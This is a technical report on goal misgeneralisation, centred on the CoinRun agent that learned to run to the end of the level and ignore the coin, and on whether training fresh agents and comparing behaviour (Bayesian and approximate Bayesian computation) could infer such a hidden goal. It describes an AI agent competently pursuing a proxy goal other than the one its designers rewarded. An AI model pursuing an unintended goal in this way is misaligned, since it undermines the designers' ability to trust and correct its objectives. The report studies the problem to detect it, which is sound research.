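# Testing whether retraining can recover the goal of an agent known to have learned the wrong one

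## The problem: reading a goal from behaviour when training may have taught the wrong one

Goal inference means working out what an agent is after by watching what it does. This is difficult for software agents that learn by trial and error, because an agent may learn to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded, even when they know exactly what that was. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent in CoinRun, a simple platform video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent was trained on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. One proposed way to recover such an agent's goal is to train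 fresh agents, some with a reward for getting the coin and others with a reward for reaching the end, and see whose behaviour matches. It isn't obvious whether this procedure would identify the goal as the end of the level, where the agent goes, or the coin, which its training rewarded, because rewarding the coin is what produced an agent that runs past it.

### How an agent learns

In reinforcement learning an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number. In CoinRun it gives 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the episode (one attempt at one level), and 0 for everything else. A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour: for each state, a probability for each available action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return, where the return is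 the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Langosco and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a coin is worth about 9 if the agent reaches it after 100 steps and about 8.2 if it takes 200. This gives the agent some reason to hurry.

The training distribution is the range of situations from which training draws its episodes. For CoinRun, it consisted of 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. These are the original levels, while randomised levels have the coin in a random reachable place. The reward function assigns values in both, but the agent never encountered a randomised level in training, so no reward from those levels shaped its behaviour.

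Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO repeatedly collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes several passes of updates over that batch, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. To limit each update, it computes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes any gain from pushing the ratio outside a narrow band, 0.8 to 1.2 in the CoinRun experiments. Nothing in this procedure refers to a goal, so any policy that collects the coins in the original levels is good enough.

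Chance partly determines which of those policies training produces. The random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, fixes the network's initial weights and the random draws during training. Two runs with the same reward and levels but different seeds produce different networks, which may behave alike on the original levels but differently elsewhere.

### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

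Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent trained on a reward $R$ gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward $R'$. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective. In this report, $R$ is the intended goal (getting the coin) and $R'$ is a proxy goal (going to the right-hand end), a goal that earned the same reward in training.

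The condition that the agent acts capably is mainly what separates goal misgeneralisation from other failures. An agent that falls into the first pit also misses the coin, but its fall is no reason to think it has a goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show the contrast within a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralisation, skilfully following the partner around the obstacles while collecting repeated penalties.

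Langosco and colleagues also turn the distinction into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$ through an environment: that it came from an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and that it came from a "device" $d$, a rule that maps observations to actions with no goal in it. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand ($\eta$):

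$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low while $p_{\rm agt}$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}$ on average. On a 20-by-20 grid, paths that headed straight for the goal's former location got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, while paths that wandered at random without crossing a memorised route got 0.07. But the researchers had scripted both kinds of path to imitate the two failures, so the result shows only that the formula separates clean cases, not how well it would work on trained networks.

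Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to succeed there. If a CoinRun agent lacks the skill to reach a coin on a high ledge, its failure shows a gap in its abilities, whatever it does next. Shah and colleagues define a goal as a task that the agent's behaviour amounts to performing well, so the network doesn't have to represent or desire it. This report uses the same definition.

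Researchers can check for competence using returns alone. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that its policies performed capably on levels where the intended and proxy goals coincide. On levels where the goals differ, it also scored the policies by the proxy goal, which was not used in training, and found that they kept enough skill to pursue it. Without such a check, a low score for the intended goal could simply mean that the agent was incompetent.

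### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the reward that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns a policy. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment and identified its central difficulty, which is that any given policy is optimal under many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere.

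Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Other differences do change the best policy, but perhaps only in states where the observer never saw the agent, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. The original CoinRun levels have this problem. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" call for the same behaviour in them, so even a million recorded episodes would not separate the two goals, though randomised levels can.

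An observer can infer an agent's reward from its behaviour only by assuming something about how rewards lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. An agent might run past a coin, for example. If agents with the coin reward always act perfectly, this one has some other reward. If they are clumsy, it may have tried for the coin and missed. Under a perverse model in which agents avoid whatever they value, running past the coin would even be evidence that the agent values it. The behaviour is the same in all three cases, so observing it doesn't show which model to use.

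The plainest behavioural model is the one Ng and Russell adopted, that the agent acts optimally. It is brittle, since a single mistake rules out the true reward. Boltzmann rationality softens it:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^{\star}(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^{\star}(s,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q^{\star}(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better action. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, an agent takes the better one about 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 5$. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a related model. In its simplest form, the probability of a whole path grows exponentially with the reward along it. A later version assumes that the agent maximises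 its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions, and so treats poor actions as random mistakes.

These softer models all treat error as noise around the right action. That assumption suits a tired human demonstrator better than a neural network, whose errors can be systematic because its training was lopsided. Noisy optimality gives a sensible answer on CoinRun. An agent that wanted the coin would seldom run past it, so the end of the level is the likelier goal. But suppose an agent had trained only on levels where it never needed to turn back, and so never learned to turn. It would miss any coins behind it even if it wanted them, and under a noisily optimal model it would appear indifferent to coins.

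*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives a recent reason to include training in the model. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent in mazes that held two objects at once. A single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. But after the second stage, agents were still somewhat drawn to features of the first-stage object, even when the second-stage object did not share them. Two agents with the same latest reward can therefore have different goals, and a model that goes directly from reward to behaviour cannot represent that difference.

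Langosco and colleagues mention a behavioural model that allows for the possibility that training taught the wrong goal. It defines $p(\tau \mid R)$ as the probability of seeing the path $\tau$ from an agent actually trained on $R$. This is the idea behind retraining-based inference. They dismiss it in a footnote as intractable to compute in practice, and nobody appears to have published a full run of it since.

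### Bayes' rule with two candidates

Whatever the behavioural model, Bayes' rule turns it into a verdict. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), proposed treating an agent's actions as evidence that updates a probability distribution over reward functions:

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\text{behaviour})}$$

$P(R)$ is the prior, the probability of a candidate reward before anyone looks at the behaviour. $P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)$ is the likelihood, the probability of that behaviour if $R$ were the right candidate. The left side is the posterior. The denominator only makes the posteriors of all the candidates add up to one.

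Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are two candidates and that the behavioural model gives these likelihoods for one randomised level:

| What the agent does | If the reward is the coin | If the reward is the end |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the coin and reaches the end | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Anything else | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The two candidate goals, the coin and the end of the level, each start with a prior of 0.5. The agent passes the coin and reaches the end. Prior times likelihood is 0.05 for the coin and 0.35 for the end, so the posterior for the end is 0.35 / 0.40, or 0.875. The ratio of the two likelihoods, 0.7 / 0.1 = 7, is the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one candidate over the other, whatever the prior. If the agent does the same in a second level, the factors multiply to 49 and the posterior rises to 0.98. If it dies on an obstacle in a third level,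 that level's factor is 0.3 / 0.9, which lowers the product to about 16 and the posterior to 0.94.

An observer who began with odds of nine to one in favour of the coin would put the probability that the goal is the end of the level at only 0.44 after the first level and 0.84 after the second. In the original levels, both candidate goals predict the same run to the right, so the Bayes factor stays at 1 and each observer keeps their prior.

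Multiplying the factors assumes that the agent's behaviour on each level is independent given the reward. Ramachandran and Amir can make a similar assumption about single actions because they treat the agent's policy as fixed by the reward. A trained agent's policy also depends on the training seed. If a training run happens to produce an agent that skips coins, that agent will skip them in level after level, so the figure of 49 overstates the evidence.

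The more serious question is where the 0.1 comes from. On a noisily optimal model, it is how often an agent that wants the coin runs past it by mistake. Under retraining, it is how often agents trained on the coin reward run past the coin, and the CoinRun agent was trained that way too. If the fresh agents turn out as it did, the entry rises from 0.1 towards 0.7 and the Bayes factor falls towards 1. The agent's behaviour would then provide little or no evidence about which goal it has, even though its habits are plain to anyone who watches it play.

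### Why the first trials need a known answer

A posterior probability of 0.98 for one goal does not show that the behavioural model behind it is any good. With two candidate goals, the probabilities add up to one even if both candidates are wrong. It is therefore sensible to try the method first on agents whose goals researchers have established in some other way. CoinRun has two candidates and a goal that shows within a few episodes, so a failure there would be a strong reason to distrust the method on an agent whose goal nobody knows. A success would be weaker evidence in the method's favour, because harder cases will have more candidates.

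Researchers commonly test inverse reinforcement learning against a known answer, but the answer they usually use won't work here. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, sampled a reward function for each, and simulated two kinds of agent on them. One learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the best policy, and the other planned a limited number of steps ahead. Ramachandran and Amir then measured how far the inferred reward was from the one the agent had used for learning or planning.

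That standard is fair for agents that behave almost optimally for their reward. In CoinRun, it would count a method as fully correct for identifying the coin as the agent's goal, since training rewarded the coin. The correct answer has to come from the agent's behaviour in levels designed to distinguish between the possible goals, with the coin moved away from the end and the end wall altered so that the agent can pass through it.

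## The CoinRun agent and the evidence for what it learned

Researchers first described the CoinRun agent's habit of ignoring the coin in 2021, and several groups have since tried to explain it. There is strong evidence that the agent doesn't pursue the coin, but the evidence about what it pursues instead is less clear. This complicates the test, because checking whether retraining recovers the agent's goal requires knowing that goal.

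### The game and the training

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents perform on levels they were not trained on. A program builds each level from a number, so the same number always gives the same level and the supply of levels is practically unlimited. Touching an obstacle, whether fixed or moving, kills the character. A level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. The coin is the only source of reward, so an agent that dies loses only the chance to reach it.

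CoinRun's designers wanted a game that existing algorithms could master. They reported that, with enough levels and training, their agents learned a nearly optimal policy for all CoinRun levels. But the coin was also at the far right in levels the agents had not trained on, so no one could tell from high scores there whether an agent was going for the coin or for the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues used the hard setting of CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels. They trained the agent for 200 million time steps on the 100,000 original levels. Its network receives only the current screen image and has no memory, so the agent cannot remember a coin that has dropped out of view. Failing to go back for such a coin is therefore poor evidence about the agent's goal, and running past a visible coin is better evidence.

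### Moving the coin

When Langosco and colleagues tested their agent on randomised levels, it still avoided enemies and obstacles as it ran past the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an earlier account of the same project, adds that the agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident.

jbkjr and Langosco also tried the modified levels on a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published for *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of what such networks detect in the image. That agent behaved in the same way, which makes it unlikely that the habit came from some quirk of one group's training code. Jacob Hilton, the lead author of that study, commented under the post that there was no doubt the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. Hilton also noticed a complication. The published agent had trained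 on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. For that agent, then, more had changed than the position of the coin.

To see how stable the habit was, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with different shares of randomised levels. They recorded how often each agent died or got stuck on levels like those in training, and how often it missed the coin but still reached the end on randomised levels. These misses became far less common when just 2% of the training levels were randomised, and larger shares reduced them further. One reader of the 2021 account estimated that the 2% share reduced them by about a factor of three. The same reader pointed out that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, and suggested that these agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not quite learned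 what to do instead.

The 2% result shows that this kind of network can learn to go for the coin with the same reward and algorithm. The original agent's habit of going right therefore came from its training levels, where looking for the coin earned no more reward than going right. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that the agent learned to "go as far right as possible" because that policy is simple to express in actions. That explanation is plausible, but the sweep doesn't test it.

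### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores coins will still pick up many of them, because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level. A count of collected coins therefore means little without an estimate of how many such an agent would have collected.

Langosco and colleagues made such an estimate by treating the coin as invisible and recording how often the agent would have hit it anyway. This gave them the failure rate to expect from an agent that ignored coins. The actual agent, trained only on original levels, failed somewhat less often, perhaps because the sight of a coin attracts it slightly. But their measure counts only episodes in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, so the measured failure rate would also fall if a coin in an unfamiliar place made the agent die or get stuck more often.

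When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found no sign that the agents were attracted to the coin. They used a network with memory, about 100 million levels, and a different algorithm, V-MPO. They placed the coin by choosing a horizontal position and dropping it until it landed on something solid. Their results average over 10 training seeds, with 1,000 test episodes for each set of trained weights. Agents trained with the coin at the end again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle. Making the coin invisible barely changed their average reward, which suggests that they had been hitting coins by chance. Because these agents had memory, forgetting coins that have left the screen cannot be the whole explanation for their behavior. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins throughout the level, so a modest change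 to the training levels removed the behavior, as in the earlier sweep.

The two invisible-coin results differ, but they don't flatly contradict each other. The groups used different agents and placed coins differently, and one measured a failure rate while the other measured average reward. Both comparisons usefully keep the agent's skill fixed, since the same network plays with and without a visible coin.

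In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared their agent with a script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. They trained the agent using the method of Langosco and colleagues. The agent got the coin 59.13% of the time on 50,000 randomised levels, and the script got it 55.50% of the time.

The sampling error of the agent's figure over 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.63 points. But the trained agent, unlike the script, has learned to avoid monsters and lava and to get past places where the script gets stuck, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this plausibly explains the whole gap. When they watched the agent play one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with a coin visible behind it, which is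 hard to reconcile with even a moderate interest in coins.

Armstrong and colleagues were promoting their proprietary algorithm, ACE, so their account of its success deserves some caution, but the result is still useful for comparison. Their ACE agent first trained on original levels, then used unrewarded experience of randomised levels to work out two possible rewards. After a human picked the coin reward, the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps and got the coin on 71.70% of levels. A script that can't see coins got 56%. Because the gap between that script and an agent that aims for coins is so narrow, the number of coins collected doesn't distinguish the two goals well. It is more informative to look at what an agent does when a coin is in view, or to count how often it reaches the proxy goal, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* did for other agents.

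The ACE agent also provides evidence about whether the failure is one of goals or of ability. Shah and colleagues judge this by how much further tuning the agent would need to succeed. The extra 100,000 steps were 0.05% of the original 200 million, so the necessary skills were probably mostly in place already. The evidence is indirect, because the ACE agent saw two frames at a time and was a different network from the standard agent.

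These figures allow two calculations, both only illustrative because the groups' test levels differ. First, an agent that ignores coins misses about 41% of them on randomised levels, so if such levels make up 2% of its training, it misses a coin for this reason in at most about 0.8% of episodes. That small loss was apparently enough to change what training produced. Second, if one of the replication's 10 agents, each trained from a different seed, had gone for coins as successfully as the ACE agent, the average reward would have risen by less than 0.2 points out of 10. "Nearly identical" averages are good evidence about the typical agent, but an exception could go unnoticed in them, and retraining-based inference depends on how often such exceptions occur.

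The rate at which an agent reaches the end of a level also needs a baseline. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the reward of completely random play on unseen CoinRun levels at the easy setting, with the coin in its usual place at the end. The reward was 3.28 out of 10, which means random play reached the coin in about a third of episodes, so reaching the end of an easy level is weak evidence that an agent has any goal.

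Keshari also found that scores depend on whether the evaluator samples actions from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable action. Keshari's CoinRun agents averaged 5.72 on unseen levels with sampled actions and 3.57 with the most probable ones, and the lower score was statistically indistinguishable from random play. Those agents were trained for only 8 million steps. The difference shrinks as a policy settles on one action in each state, so it may be small for an agent trained 25 times as long. Even so, a description of what the agent does in randomised levels is incomplete unless it states how actions were chosen.

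### A wall the agent can walk through

The agent's failure to collect the coin rules out the coin as its goal but doesn't show what its goal is. In the original levels the coin lay next to a tall wall at the right-hand end, so training might have taught the agent to seek the wall, or simply to keep moving right. Both habits produce the same run in a level where the coin's position is randomised.

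Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent was seeking the end wall or moving right by making the wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Their agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

| What the agent might pursue | Coin moved elsewhere | End wall made permeable |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
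| The end wall | Runs past the coin to the wall | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Moving right | Runs past the coin to the wall | Goes through and continues |
| The end of the level | Runs past the coin to the wall | Depends on where the level now ends |

That agent showed no exceptions in 114 episodes, so its true rate of exceptions is probably below 3%. Because the episodes all come from one agent, they aren't evidence of how another training run would have turned out. However, Langosco and colleagues report that the basic pattern, competent play towards the wrong objective, was consistent across several training seeds.

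The experiment is strong evidence against the wall being the policy's goal. It supports "move right" a little less than the perfect score suggests, because an original level ended as soon as the agent took the coin beside the wall, so training never taught it what to do beyond that point. An agent that had learned to reach the end of the level might therefore continue through the wall. A level whose route doubled back, so that the end lay to the left of an earlier stretch, would better distinguish moving right from reaching the end.

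### What the value network responds to

Besides the policy, the agent's network has a value network, or critic, which estimates the discounted reward the agent will get from the current state onwards. During training, PPO uses this estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. When the agent plays, it picks actions from the policy without using the estimate, so it can choose actions that lead to states to which the critic assigns a low value.

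In CoinRun, the value network learned to favour the wall at the end of the level, while the policy learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues showed the value network 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a visible coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also computed which pixels most influenced the estimate, and found that the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin. In the permeable-wall levels, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent right, through the wall.

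A value network predicts reward, and in the original levels a nearby wall was a strong sign that reward was coming. The network's high estimate at the wall shows which feature it uses for prediction, but doesn't settle whether the agent wants the wall. Still, someone who looked for the agent's goal in its value estimates would get a different answer from someone who watched it play.

jbkjr and Langosco used the tools of *Understanding RL Vision* to check whether the network registers the coin at all, and got mixed results. In ordinary levels, the tools had picked out one feature that appeared to detect coins, and the value network seemed to give the coin positive weight. In randomised levels, the value network generally did not, and coins appeared in several features, sometimes together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. jbkjr and Langosco concluded that the network was sensitive to coins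 in some context-dependent way. Hilton advised caution because the method illustrates each feature with the images that activate it most, and coins can appear in most of those images even if the feature gives them little weight.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on original levels and an expert on randomised ones, then let the first agent hand over control to the expert when it was uncertain which action to take. They hoped the agent would ask for help when it encountered a coin in the middle of a level, but it rarely did, and most requests came at the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises there that the coin is missing. A simpler explanation is that the agent had no training in what to do after reaching the end without a coin, so its action probabilities there were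 less settled.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on randomised levels to choose at each step whether the first agent or the expert should act. One controller received the screen image. It chose the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other received only the first agent's internal representation of the scene, taken from the layer just before its output. It chose the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without, apparently because it responded to ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers infer that the first agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin.

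If so, the agent runs past a coin because the coin doesn't affect its choice of action, not because it prefers the end to the coin. But the representation could still contain a faint trace of the coin. Calling for help near ledges worked very well, so the controller had little to gain from extracting such a trace. Earlier layers of the network may also contain information that the last one drops. A classifier trained to tell from the representation whether a coin is in view would be a more direct check. Given this evidence and the 2021 results, the network most likely responds to coins beside the end wall and hardly at all to coins elsewhere.

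### How firm the "known" goal is

Researchers describe the agent's goal in different ways. The 2021 account describes it as reaching the far right end of the level. Langosco and colleagues start with the same hypothesis but later prefer "move right", based on the evidence from the permeable wall. They also admit that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and say that a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. It was enough to show that an agent can competently pursue something other than its reward. A test of goal inference needs more than a plausible proxy, because it has to mark answers as right or wrong.

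Shah and colleagues define a goal as a task that the behaviour amounts to performing well, but this doesn't settle the wording either. They note that several goals can fit the same behaviour in a given setting, and that their definition makes goals relative to the environment, so there is no unique goal to reveal. By that standard, the agent has both the goal of moving right and the goal of reaching the end in any level where the two coincide.

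Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. They argue that when we attribute a goal to a system, we are reporting how well a chosen formal model fits it, and that another model may fit differently. One of their arguments concerns granularity, or how specifically a goal is described. A tennis player who wants to win the match behaves much like one who wants to win by a certain margin, and there is no general way to say which description is correct. CoinRun has the same problem. "Reach the end", "reach the end alive" and "reach the end within 1,000 steps" are different goals, and we can't choose between them by watching the agent play an ordinary level.

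This objection is strong against any claim to have found the one true description of the agent's goal, but much weaker against a choice between the coin and the end of the level. The two goals predict different behaviour in nearly every level where the coin lies away from the agent's path, and the agent's behaviour matches one of them. Goal-directed behaviour outside training can also be consistent enough to describe. The maze agents that Brown and Young trained had largely coherent preferences between objects they had never seen together.

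The argument does change what a successful test would establish, though. If goals are always relative to a model, then "the end of the level" is the result of one method of assigning them, which is to put the possible goals in different places and watch where the agent goes. Retraining-based inference is another method, which looks for the reward that would have produced such an agent. Agreement between the two would be encouraging. If they disagreed, a defender of retraining could reply that it had correctly identified the reward that produced the agent, and that the known answer answered a different question. That reply is coherent, but it gives up the original purpose, since the training reward was never in doubt and doesn't predict where the agent will go.

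From here on, this report describes the agent's proxy goal as going to the right-hand end of the level. Other writers use the same label, for example in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and it converts easily into a candidate reward of 10 for reaching the end, matching the original reward of 10 for the coin. The evidence from the permeable wall slightly favours "move right", but the two goals lead to the same behaviour wherever the end wall is solid. The label describes the policy, not the value network. It also leaves out any slight attraction to coins, which the experiment by Langosco and colleagues did not rule out but the replication did not find.

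## How goals are inferred from training runs

An observer using Bayes' rule to infer whether the agent's goal is the coin or the end of the level needs a likelihood for each candidate goal. Retraining-based inference gets these likelihoods from new training runs.

### The probability of a path after training

Langosco and colleagues give no formula for the likelihood they call intractable, the probability of a path $\tau$ from an agent trained on the reward $R$. Their footnote adds only that it requires a particular learning algorithm and network. But the description translates into an average over random seeds:

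$$p(\tau \mid R) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, p(\tau \mid \pi_{R,\omega}) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(\tau \mid \pi_{R,\omega_m})$$

Here $\omega$ is a seed, $\pi_{R,\omega}$ is the policy we get by training on $R$ with that seed, and $M$ is the number of training runs the observer can carry out. The policy also depends on the algorithm, the network, the levels and the length of training, which the notation leaves out, so changing any of them changes the likelihood.

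Each term in the average is easy to write down:

$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = P(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The factors $P(s_0)$ and $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ depend only on the game, so they are the same for both candidates and cancel in the Bayes factor. That leaves the action probabilities, which the trained network outputs directly.

When the observer has several episodes from the same target agent, the product over episodes has to go inside the average over seeds:

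$$p(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K \mid R) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega) \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(\tau_k \mid \pi_{R,\omega})$$

Suppose one in ten agents trained on the coin reward always runs past coins and the other nine never do. The chance that a randomly chosen agent runs past the coin in one level is 0.1. The chance that it does so in each of five levels is also 0.1, because an agent that runs past one coin runs past all of them. Averaging over seeds for each level and then multiplying the averages would give 0.00001, which is far too small.

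One of the two difficulties that make this likelihood intractable is computing time. Every term needs a full training run, and each CoinRun run took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours on one graphics processor. A few dozen runs would therefore take a lot of computing time but are feasible.

The other difficulty is that a complete path contains far more detail than anyone wants to compare. Two fresh agents might both run past the coin to the end of the level, but one typically gives the target agent's actions a probability of 0.9 and the other gives them 0.8, perhaps because it jumps slightly earlier. Over 200 steps, the first agent's likelihood is about 17 billion times the second's. The average over seeds, and therefore the choice between the coin and the end, would then depend almost entirely on whichever fresh agent happened to time its jumps most like the target agent.

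Langosco and colleagues avoided both difficulties in their gridworld check because they didn't train anything. For each candidate square, they assumed a policy that heads for the square but sometimes takes a random action, and they averaged over every possible rate of random actions. They also gave every candidate the same prior. The check therefore tested their definition with a noisy planner rather than with the training-based likelihood they had suggested.

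### Comparing behaviour instead of computing its probability

Scientists in other fields have long had simulators that they can run but whose likelihoods they can't calculate, such as the cosmological simulation that *GenSBI* (2026) gives as an example. *Pawsterior* (2026) explains that the likelihood is so hard to calculate because a simulator passes through a long series of hidden random events, and the probability of its output is a sum over every series that could have led there. Running the simulator produces a sample without calculating that sum. Training a network has the same structure. It starts from random weights, goes through 200 million steps with randomly drawn actions, and produces one agent.

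Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the unknown likelihood with a comparison. The observer simulates data under each candidate and counts how often the simulated data come close to the real data. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, write the approximate likelihood as

$$\tilde{L}_{\varepsilon}(R) = P(d_R \le \varepsilon)$$

where $d_R$ is the discrepancy between data simulated under $R$ and the observed data, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. If the discrepancy is zero only for identical data, then setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the exact likelihood. But simulated data almost never match exactly, so in practice the tolerance has to be larger.

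For CoinRun, the whole procedure would go as follows. The steps apply the general method and do not come from a published experiment.

1. List the candidate rewards and give each a prior, here 0.5 for the coin and 0.5 for the end. The prior has to ignore the fact that the target agent trained on the coin reward. An observer who used that fact would give the coin a probability of 1 and have nothing left to infer.
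2. Train several new agents on each candidate, changing the seed each time and keeping the target agent's network, algorithm and length of training. The observer also has to choose the training levels, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.
3. Run the target agent and every new agent on the same randomised levels, with the same rule for picking actions.
4. Reduce each agent's episodes to a few summary statistics, such as how often it runs past a visible coin to the end, how often it takes the coin, and how often it dies or runs out of time.
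5. Measure the discrepancy between each new agent's statistics and the target agent's, for example by adding up the absolute differences.
6. Accept the new agents whose discrepancy is within the tolerance, or give every agent a weight that falls as its discrepancy grows.
7. Multiply each candidate's acceptance rate by its prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

In an invented example, the target agent runs past the coin in 80% of the levels where it sees one, and the observer trains 20 new agents on each candidate goal. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, 6 of the coin-trained agents and 18 of the end-trained agents match the target. The acceptance rates are 0.3 and 0.9, so the Bayes factor is 3 in favour of the end and its posterior is 0.75. With a tolerance of 2 points, only one coin-trained and four end-trained agents might remain. The posterior would rise to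 0.8, but it would rest on only five agents. With a tolerance of 100 points, every agent counts as a match and the posterior equals the prior.

This version of ABC also deals with the dependence between episodes by counting each new agent once, however many levels it plays. If an agent skips coins in 1,000 levels, that counts as one training run that produced a coin-skipper.

The choice of summary statistics matters at least as much as the tolerance. A count of collected coins would discard most of the evidence, because Armstrong and colleagues found that agents that ignore coins still collect more than half of them. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski see no general rule for deciding whether a summary is informative enough, and leave it to expert knowledge or experiment. One option they recommend is to train a classifier on the data and build the discrepancy measure from it. For CoinRun, this could bring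 back the original problem, since a classifier could easily tell two agents apart by when they jump.

Newer methods train neural networks to do the comparison. *GenSBI* distinguishes networks that learn the posterior, the likelihood, the ratio of the likelihood to the overall probability of the data, or the joint distribution of parameters and data. Networks that learn the likelihood handle many observations well because they can multiply the separate likelihoods, but only if the observations are independent. Episodes from the same trained agent are not independent, so for retraining, each observation would have to be a whole agent, and a network would need a great many agents to learn from.

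### The closest worked-out algorithm

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski designed their method for an observer who sees only a summary of what an agent did. In their opening example, Alice picks her route to work partly for the scenery. They ask whether we can learn anything about which scenery she likes if we know only how long her commute takes.

In a gridworld version of this question, an agent starts from a random cell on the edge and gets a large reward for reaching the centre, which ends the episode. The cells contain two or three kinds of terrain, each with a penalty between 0 and 1 for entering it. These penalties are the unknown part of the reward. The observer knows the map but sees only the starting cell and the number of steps the agent took, and must infer the penalties from the length of the detours.

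The algorithm picks a set of penalties and trains an agent on them with Q-learning, which learns to estimate the return for each action in each state. It then simulates paths with the trained agent, reduces them to starting cells and lengths, and measures the discrepancy between these lengths and the observed ones. It repeats this for 200 sets of penalties when there are two kinds of terrain and 600 when there are three. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth surface to noisy points, estimates the discrepancy for untried penalties and guides the choice of which to try next. The tolerance is the lowest discrepancy on that surface, on the reasoning that this is the best match the model can achieve.

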